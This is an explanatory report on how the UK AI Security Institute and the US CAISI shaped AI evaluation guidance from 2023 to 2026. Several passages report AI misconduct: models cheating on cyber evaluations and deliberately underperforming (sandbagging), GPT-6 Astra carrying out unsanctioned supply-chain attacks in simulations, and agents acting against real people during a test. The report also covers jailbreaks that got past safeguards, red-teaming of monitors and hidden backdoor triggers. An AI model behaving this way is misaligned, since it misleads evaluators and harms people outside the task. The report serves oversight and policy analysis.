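# Evaluation guidance from the UK and US AI institutes since their 2025 turn toward security

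## The two institutes and their evaluation guidance before 2025

Governments and companies test AI models to find out what the models can do and how they might cause harm. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation, and evaluation guidance is a published document on how to plan, run, secure or report one.

In the fall of 2023 Britain and the United States each announced a public body to run such tests and help set standards for them. The British body opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. "The UK institute" refers to it under both names. The American body opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. "The US center" refers to it under any name. Dropping "safety" from their names doesn't necessarily mean that the two bodies dropped it from their testing. Their guidance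 is a good place to check, because that is where they spell out what they want an evaluator to do.

### What an evaluation involves

Researchers at the UK institute once put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy went from about 5% to 60% in two years, the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported. (Those models are long out of date. More recently the AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks and found the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.)

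The people who run even a quiz like this have to make four decisions, and guidance on evaluation is mostly advice about those decisions. One is which task to use. A microbiology test is meant to address the worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, but 101 questions measure that risk only loosely. A model could answer textbook questions correctly and still be no use to someone working in a laboratory.

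Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools or further training, to draw out a model's full ability. With too little elicitation, a capable model looks harmless. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and listed it among the new institute's possible research topics.

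Scoring is also difficult. For an early cyber test, the UK institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose experts broke a cyberattack into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting stolen data out. They then scored language models on each task against expert performance, but they had no baseline for people working without a model. The institute concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, and scores without such a baseline can't support a much stronger conclusion.

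The last step is deciding what to report. The UK institute said in 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and that it aimed to publish only a selection of results. This policy is sensible for testing models, but it is awkward for an institute that also wants to teach others how to test them.

Question sets are the cheapest of the four kinds of test that the AI Safety Institute described. The institute used them to decide where to send red teams, which are groups of experts who probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards (the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests). An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than with existing tools such as web search, a comparison missing from the Trail of Bits work. An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a goal and records how far it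 gets. In one example from the research group METR, evaluators gave an agent a single instruction, to steal a student's login details. In one run, it researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from.

### Who founded them, and what powers they had

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had set up earlier in 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the change on October 26 (Donelan, 2023, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

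The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. Its access to unreleased models therefore depended on goodwill, and in particular on the leading companies' agreement at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November to work with governments on testing the next generation of models. The institute could not test everything, so it chose models by rough signs of risk, such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be.

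President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. That same week, the Commerce Department announced the US center in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), saying it would support the duties Biden had just assigned. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. Elizabeth Kelly became the center's first director in February 2024.

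Congress did not establish the US center. Representative Jay Obernolte and others tried to establish and fund it through an appropriations bill in 2024, and in 2025 Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* was still urging Congress to give it a permanent basis in law. Like its British counterpart, the center relied on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models. By the fall of 2024 it had signed agreements with two leading developers and finished testing one new model before release, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

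Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. In 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the US institute as still short of "money, authority and influence".

### What they covered in 2024

The two lists of risks overlapped a good deal:

- The UK institute tested for misuse of models in chemical, biological and cyber attacks; for effects on individuals and society; for autonomous behavior, such as a model copying itself online or deceiving people; and for weak safeguards.
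- The US center and NIST worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on offensive cyber operations and on models that evade human control. They also worked on synthetic content and on the effects of AI systems on people and society.

The British program included work on societal harm, which had its own research director, the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. In one test, the institute's researchers had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend careers to invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history was described as having affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually suggested historian. The researchers chose career advice because a bias there could plausibly cost a real person money. In early 2024 the institute published these fairness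 results alongside security findings from its safeguards work with the company Faculty AI, in which simple prompting got past a model's defenses immediately and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours.

The two countries differed more in the guidance they issued. The UK institute's 2024 paper on its approach largely describes the institute's own practice, which an outside evaluator could learn from but could not follow step by step. NIST wrote guidance for others to use. It had published a voluntary generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for handling the risks of AI systems. On July 26, 2024, NIST released a draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models (NIST AI 800-1), together with Dioptra, free software for measuring how far certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. It had also started ARIA, a program for testing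 AI systems in their social setting, and a public challenge on generative AI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's own *Guidelines* (2024) page, last updated on January 17, 2025, listed only one document, the second draft of the misuse guidance, which was still open for comment.

### Executive Order 14110

July 26, 2024 was the deadline Biden had given NIST, 270 days after he signed the order.

Section 4.1 of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to produce the generative AI companion to the risk framework and a similar companion on secure software development. NIST also had to start work on guidance and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for testing what AI models can do, especially where their abilities could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and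 biosecurity. It had to write guidelines that would let developers run red-team tests, and help make testing environments available. Biden also told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats.

These orders applied to government bodies, including NIST, which had to write the guidelines. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines.

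In Section 4.2, by contrast, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to impose a reporting requirement. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the results of red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department settled on a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies did report, and in the fall of 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly.

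Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report test results "based on guidance developed by NIST", so NIST's voluntary guidance would have shaped a mandatory report. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The section did not require them to give the government their models for its own testing.

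### What the revocation left standing

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It is one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might conflict with a new policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those items, or propose doing so. He also ordered an AI action plan within 180 days.

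Companies' duty to report ended immediately. In June, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirmed that the reporting requirements "are no longer in force". The order on which the proposed quarterly reporting rule was based was also no longer in effect.

Trump's revocation of the order ended NIST's deadlines under it but did not by itself withdraw any document NIST had published. Whether each one would stand now depended on the review. Five months later, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the place of this work in the new administration's aims was still "to be determined".

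NIST also had older instructions from Congress that no president can revoke. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told it to develop a risk framework and to support technical standards for trustworthy AI. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress added testbeds and research on AI in cybersecurity. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, updated in March 2026, still cites both laws as grounds for the agency's work and marks Biden's order as rescinded. The 2020 law also includes an instruction to support standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias. Trump had opened Executive Order 14179 by calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and work on social harms seemed the most likely to be cut in his review. Yet on paper that work had a firmer legal basis than most of NIST's work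 on biology or cyber under Biden's order.

The US center was less secure. Trump did not abolish it, but no law protected it. In an October 2024 National Security Memorandum, Biden had made it the government-wide hub for testing advanced models. That memorandum is not among the 78 entries, but Trump ordered a review of all Biden-era National Security Memorandums, so the center's role as hub was also in doubt.

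### Four outcomes

From early 2025, evaluation guidance in either country could be paused, reframed or continued. It was paused if the work stopped or stayed unfinished, including when a draft went out for comment and no final version followed, even if nobody announced that the work was over. It was reframed if the responsible body kept it but changed its purpose or wording, as when a test that began as a safety measure carried on as a security measure. It continued if the body kept it as it was. Reframed and continued guidance can be hard to tell apart, because a document can get a new title page while its method stays the same, or keep its title page while its method changes.

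The fourth outcome is that the work became newly required, meaning that someone with authority ordered a government body to do it for the first time. Such an order applies to the agency, and companies may have no obligations under it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, for example, gave federal agencies AI security tasks, some of them due within 60 days. The Congressional Research Service's report on the order, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that oversight of the companies that build the models stayed voluntary, and that they needed neither a license nor clearance before release.

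## The UK institute's change of name and the guidance it has published since

At the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the same day, officials explained the name with a list of risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Weapons and cyberattacks were already on the institute's list. Crime was the addition, and Kyle gave it a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's subjects was AI-made images of child sexual abuse and how to stop people from producing them. (Earlier that month the government had announced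 that it would outlaw owning AI tools optimized for making such images.)

The institute would also work more closely with the defense and security services. It would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science arm, to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security.

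Ministers' statements about bias and free speech changed slightly over the next ten days. The press release said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On February 24, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) repeated this and added that other parts of the department were handling these matters. The Fairness Innovation Challenge funded work on bias and discrimination, and a separate program on AI assurance dealt with safe adoption across the economy. But in a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The press release had left open the possibility that the institute was giving up some of its earlier work, but the written statement implied that it was not.

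In the letter, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and it has since tested Chinese open-weight models as well as American closed ones.

### Whether the work changed

Kyle said in the press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said there that it had focused on security from the start. Ten months later, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in a review of its 2025 that "we've shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's account.

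The institute's four areas of testing in 2024 are the baseline. The best guide to its later work is the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026. The table below compares examples from the index with examples from the institute's 2024 account of its methods.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tests of models' chemical and biological abilities (2024) | Filtering of training data in open-weight protein models (2026) |
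| Cyberattacks | Separate attack tasks (2024) | Simulated attacks with many steps (2026) |
| Loss of control | Agent tests, plans for safety cases (2024) | Self-replication (2025), sabotage of safety research (2026) |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get past models' defenses (2024) | An automated attack on the best-defended systems (2026) |
| Influence on people | Whether people want humanlike AI (2024) | Persuasion and voters (2025), sycophancy (2026) |
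| Crime | No post | Child abuse images (2025), fraud (2026) |
| Bias | Career advice to teenagers (2024) | No post |

Most of the rows continue after the renaming. Kyle's letter kept loss of control among the risks, even though "security" suggests an enemy and a model can escape its developers' control without one. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks could come "from the models themselves". A month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* still named misuse, loss of control and "potentially destabilising effects" on society as risks to work on. In May, the institute's *Our Research Agenda* called them all "serious security risks".

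The institute's research on persuasion is a better test of how far its remit narrowed. On December 4, 2025, it announced that *Science* had published its study, based on large-scale experiments, of what makes conversational AI more persuasive. Two months earlier, it had reported a study of whether chatbots informed or misinformed voters who used them for political information. Neither study is about weapons or hacking, but both can be read as security research, since Kyle had promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Persuasion had also been on the agenda since 2024, when the AI Safety Institute listed the ability to persuade or deceive humans among the risks of autonomous systems.

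Other work fits the institute's new name badly because it has little to do with security in any sense. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks.

The index has no post on bias after the renaming. This is limited evidence that the work stopped, since the 2024 career-advice test never had its own post either and appeared inside a longer account of the institute's methods. But Kyle also said plainly that the institute would not focus on bias, so it probably did stop this work. The "won't change" claim was therefore mostly true. The institute dropped one small line of testing that Kyle's written statement implied had never been a priority, added work on crime, and continued nearly everything else under a different description.

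### Testing safeguards against misuse

The UK institute published the first substantial guidance from this period, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, on February 4, 2025, ten days before it was renamed the AI Security Institute. It later added a note about the change of name at the top of the post, but the text still begins "At the AI Safety Institute". The post introduces a paper by the institute's safeguards team, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, and a template of questions for developers to answer.

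Its readers are mainly the companies that build the models, since they design the safeguards and hold most of the evidence. The team recommends that they work through five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** A developer turns its own policies into claims that a test could show to be false. "Users are not allowed" to carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes "safeguards must prevent" them from doing so. The developer should also write down which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
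2. **Set out the safeguards plan.** The developer lists what it will use. System safeguards stop a person who has access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep such people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can come from red-teaming all the safeguards together or one at a time, from running the system on existing sets of harmful requests, or from automated attacks. A third party should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
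4. **Plan regular reassessment.** People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, so a good result at release can go out of date.
5. **Decide whether all this is enough.** The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements from the first step and will go on meeting them. The team sees value in showing it to outsiders for criticism and publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

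The first step commits a company to preventing misuse by a particular kind of attacker, and a red team can test whether it does. A company that promised only to forbid misuse could never fail a test, because its rule would still stand however many people broke it.

The last step is the weak point because the developer sets the requirement and then judges whether its own evidence meets it, and the five steps include no common pass mark. If a red team needs 40 hours to get past a model's defenses, for example, how reassuring that is depends on who the attackers are, how many of them would give up sooner and how much harm the rest could do.

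The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025), written with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, describes an example safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. In the example, a hypothetical developer red-teams each part of its safeguards separately, because testing everything at once is often impractical, and estimates how much effort an attacker would need to get past each one. It then combines these estimates to assess how much the safeguards as a whole would slow attackers down.

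That picture goes into what the institute calls an uplift model, a calculation of how far such obstacles would deter misuse in the real world. The calculation also needs the results of dangerous-capability tests and an account of who might attack and how. The result is an estimate of risk, which the developer can compare with a level it set beforehand. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate, for instance through a bounty program that pays people to report jailbreaks. If the risk rises too high, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the AI model.

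This fills the gap in the February principles, but it relies on a link between the effort an attack takes and whether the attacker gives up. Unlike the red-team result, which is measured, that link is largely a judgment about human behavior, and readers can miss this when the final number is stated confidently. The institute offered the example as one of several approaches. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards, or society could better protect whatever the model might attack.

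### Drawing out a model's full ability

A safety case of this kind can be no more reliable than the capability tests behind it, and those depend heavily on elicitation. The AI Security Institute published its guidance on elicitation on July 16, 2025, according to its *Science of Evaluations* page. Staff had spent two months standardizing how their teams ran elicitation experiments, and they released the resulting checklist with a summary, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

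The guidance cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. An evaluator who skips elicitation is, in effect, testing a much weaker model than an attacker could have. Elicitation techniques include prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating several answers and choosing the best, and running several copies of a model that criticize each other. Evaluators can also build a scaffold, a program around the model that leads it through repeated rounds of work.

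Before the main experiment, the researcher has to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a prompt helped. The researcher must also guard against data leakage and against differences between the development tasks and the final test tasks. Refining a prompt on the same 50 tasks later used for scoring, for example, will inflate the score.

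The institute calls the next part craftsmanship. The researcher looks for egregious failures and fixes them, checks that the model is using its tools properly, and tries prompting techniques that might still raise performance. If an agent fails a hacking task because it can't open a file, the result doesn't measure its hacking ability. The institute admits that some of this work relies on intuition, and treats those parts of the checklist as norms that will change.

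Researchers report their results in a consistent format and include the negative ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat a failed experiment. Negative results also help outsiders, because a reader who sees only the best of 30 prompts can't judge how easily an ordinary user would have found that one.

The checklist doesn't settle how much elicitation is enough, and there may be no general answer. The institute suggests matching the effort to the attacker. A novice may not know which prompts to try or how to recognize a good answer, while a well-funded group can pay for many copies of a model working together. On this view, one model has several relevant levels of ability, and an evaluator should say which kind of attacker a score refers to.

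Later results made it harder to decide when to stop a test. In 2026 the institute found that raising the usual cap on how much computing an agent may use during a test changes the agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the most advanced systems appear to be improving. A cyber study with the security company Irregular also suggested that tests need large computing budgets. A score is therefore hard to interpret if its budget isn't given, and hard to compare with scores from tests that used a different budget. The institute has since released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they have settled.

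Evaluators who try to elicit a model's full abilities also assume that the model is trying. In December 2025 the institute reported a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. In July 2026 it found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can cause the opposite error, because a model can get a high score without having the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

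### The Engineering Playbook

Evaluators who look only at final scores can easily miss this sort of cheating. They can catch it by reading the transcript, the log of what an agent did during the test. Over the past two years, the institute has built a good deal of software for reading transcripts and for the rest of an evaluator's work. It made parts of the research stack behind its own evaluations open source with the Engineering Playbook, released on June 18, 2026.

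The playbook builds on Inspect, the testing framework that the institute made available to everyone in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, the tools a model may use, multi-turn conversations, and grading by another model. The institute later added Inspect Scout, for analyzing transcripts, and a toolkit for sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where an agent can act without reaching real systems. In the fall of 2026, it added Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, pick out what needs a closer look, and check interpretations against the transcript.

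An evaluator who works this way defines the task and the permitted tools, runs the agent inside a sandbox, keeps the transcript and reads it before trusting the score. None of this is compulsory, but software has an advantage over a checklist because people adopt the practice along with the tool. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the standard for governments, testing firms and AI companies. The institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it showed the playbook to its counterparts abroad at a meeting in Seoul in July.

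The release is also a change from 2024, when the institute kept its methods confidential. The institute can share its testing tools and still withhold particular test questions.

### The technical priorities of October 2026

By the fall of 2026, the AI Security Institute was more concerned with when to test than how. On September 22, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed the country to work toward principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute followed on October 12 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. Staff wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

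The 2025 safeguard principles assume that the developer's main decision is whether to release a model, and that the evidence has to be ready by then. But if a model can already do damage while its developer is training it or using it internally, a test just before release comes too late. The institute had begun to address this in its own work, and in July it reported on red-teaming the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

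The October document is an agenda for developers, and it gives an outside evaluator less to do than the safeguard template or the elicitation checklist does. In it, institute staff list the technical practices and controls they think developers need most urgently, and propose to develop these with industry, other governments and technical bodies such as the US center. They hope the resulting best practice will later inform formal standards. They wrote that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

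It couldn't have done so anyway, because it has no legal power over them.

### Whether the institute is independent enough

Critics had raised concerns about the institute's closeness to the companies on the day it was renamed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, saw the new partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier models for defense and national security. She argued that the models would be dangerous in those uses because they have security flaws and an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to the models being declared safe before they were ready. She wanted the kind of independent evaluation that safety-critical systems get,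 "insulated from industry partnerships".

The timing supported her, since the government announced the new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services. A different government unit had negotiated the agreement, but its staff and the institute's both worked for Kyle.

The nearest thing to a reply from the government is Kyle's written statement ten days later, which doesn't mention AI Now. He presented the partnerships as a strength because working with the companies let the government run scientific tests of new capabilities and the risks they pose. He didn't explain how the AI Security Institute could be strict with companies it depends on for those tests. In 2024, under its old name, the institute had written that it improved safety "by acting as a constructive partner to frontier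 AI developers".

There is some evidence that the partnerships haven't stopped the institute from publishing findings that reflect badly on AI companies. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) Still, the institute said in 2024 that it would publish only a selection of its results, so outsiders can't tell what it leaves out. Khlaaf's worry about dependence now looks stronger than it did in 2025, though her worry about superficial scrutiny looks weaker.

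### The debate over voluntary access

On September 22, 2026, the day of Burnham's promise about standards, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. By Kelly's count, Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month.

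The institute got its access back after 17 days. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that it could no longer take early access for granted, and that only legislation could make that access a right rather than a matter of goodwill. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. She wrote that it kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but was "treading a delicate path".

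The argument for a legal power is that a company can stop cooperating at any time, which gives the tester a reason to avoid offending it. Yet it isn't clear that such a power would have helped in September, when the obstacle was a request from the US government to American companies. A British law would have left those companies with contradictory demands from two governments, and they would probably have been more reluctant to offend their own. A legal power is better suited to dealing with a company that simply doesn't want to cooperate. The institute might also lose some of the informal help it gets now.

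Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and do more work that doesn't require it. It could help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that meet them. This would be fairly consistent with the institute's founding promise not to certify any AI system as safe, because the certificate would go to the tester and not to the model. They also want more research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They concede that supporting a testing industry would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

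The institute's own security was also under scrutiny that autumn. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during an evaluation, and it could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

### The directors' letter of November 29, 2026

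The institute's two directors wrote to Burnham at the end of November. He published their four-page letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) and read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

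In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involved, which they called recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, their conclusion, they wrote that they believed, again with great uncertainty, that on the current course capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

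In 2024 the institute had already listed the ability to create more capable models than themselves among the risks from autonomous systems. It was then something to test for, but by November 2026 the directors were describing how companies already work. If each model helps to build the next one, evaluators have less time with each, and the most important models may be ones that a company uses internally and hasn't offered to anyone for testing. The letter thus strengthens the case that the institute made in October for controls during development.

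Burnham answered with four principles for an international agreement. Humans must be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good. He told the committee that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which would bring them closer to models in development than pre-release testing does.

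An evaluator working inside a company may not be free to report its findings. Liam Byrne, the MP who had raised the subject, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that one evaluator published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was necessary.

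*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The announcement included no new power to demand a model for testing, so the government was relying on persuasion for now. The bill it promised to pass covers the cyber security of essential services, data centers and IT providers. The announcement also included £500 million from the latest budget, on top of an earlier £200 million, to be shared between testing frontier AI, cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and local councils. The institute is to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

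## The US institute's conversion into a center for standards and innovation

In March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium, the outside organizations that help the US center develop AI guidelines and standards. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had joined about a year earlier, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not.

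This kind of contract, a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, sets the terms on which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. It covers their joint work, not the partner's products, so an AI company could sign it without changing how it tests its own models. The wording can still affect guidance, because members can learn from it what NIST wants to work on with them.

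The revision came as Trump's campaign against "ideological bias" in AI was spreading beyond the White House. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April his directive had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners, and that it raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape NIST's evaluations of powerful AI systems. NIST has long protected its reputation for staying out of politics.

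Testing for bias can mean checking whether a model treats people differently because of who they are, as the UK institute did when it tested a model's career advice to teenagers. It can also mean checking whether a model's answers favor one political side, which is the kind of bias Trump's directive addresses. This is harder to test scientifically because someone first has to decide what a neutral answer would be. Congress's 2020 instruction to NIST to support standards for bias testing remained in force, regardless of what the consortium's members signed.

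### The six tasks of June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center, which the table compares with the institute's earlier work. The second task has two rows because Lutnick kept one half of it and changed the other.

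| Task in June 2025 | Before 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Draft guidance on managing misuse of powerful models | Reframed |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Continued |
| Lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Work on weapons, cyber operations and models that evade human control | Reframed |
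| Assess US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and international competition | Not among its listed subjects | Newly required |
| Look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | Not among its listed subjects | Newly required |
| Coordinate testing with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Government-wide hub for testing advanced models | Continued |
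| Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of international standards | Cooperation with institutes abroad | Reframed |

The agreements changed least, and they stayed voluntary. Officials said the institute's first two agreements would help advance "safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all" when NIST announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. So the institute was already promoting innovation under Biden, and Lutnick's department dropped the words "safe and trustworthy".

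Commerce told the center to concentrate its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but didn't define "demonstrable". The natural reading is a risk that an evaluator can show in a test today, such as a model finding and exploiting a flaw in real software. In 2025 that reading could have been a reason to put off work on models that escape human control, since much of the worry was about future systems. It is a weaker reason now that GPT-6 Astra has carried out unsanctioned attacks in the UK institute's simulations.

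NIST's 2024 draft guidelines were about people misusing a powerful model. The center's new guidelines are to cover "the security of AI systems", which could mean only protecting those systems from attackers. A model that is well protected against theft and tampering can still help its ordinary users do harm. But Commerce also wanted the center to test for biological and chemical dangers, so it probably didn't intend to exclude misuse.

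The two tasks on foreign systems require a different kind of evaluation. To compare American and adversary models fairly, an evaluator has to give both the same tests under the same conditions and put equal effort into eliciting their capabilities. The scores provide little information about how widely people have adopted a foreign system, so measuring adoption requires data on downloads and customers. Finding backdoors is harder still. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary tests and find nothing.

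The last task is the oddest for a testing body. Commerce wanted the center to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If the center finds a serious danger in an American model, it gives those governments a good argument for regulating it. The center can test models and oppose foreign regulation honestly, but it now has a reason to avoid publicizing some of its results, and outsiders have a reason to wonder whether it is doing so.

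Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It's unclear which of the institute's standards he meant, since companies had never been required to follow its guidance and the reporting requirement had ended in January. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found the language "somewhat contradictory", since Lutnick also wanted the center to hold AI systems to national security standards.

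### What the statement left out

The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It also omits several subjects that the institute and NIST had covered earlier: models that evade human control, synthetic content, the effects of AI on people and society, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

The phrase "such as" leaves the list of national security risks open, so an unlisted risk isn't necessarily excluded. Nuclear weapons may be missing because the US government classifies most information about how to build them, which leaves little for a center that leads unclassified tests. The center also has to coordinate with the Department of Energy. Other parts of NIST could continue work on synthetic content and social effects, but the removal of social subjects from the center's own work looks deliberate, because none of its six tasks comes close to them.

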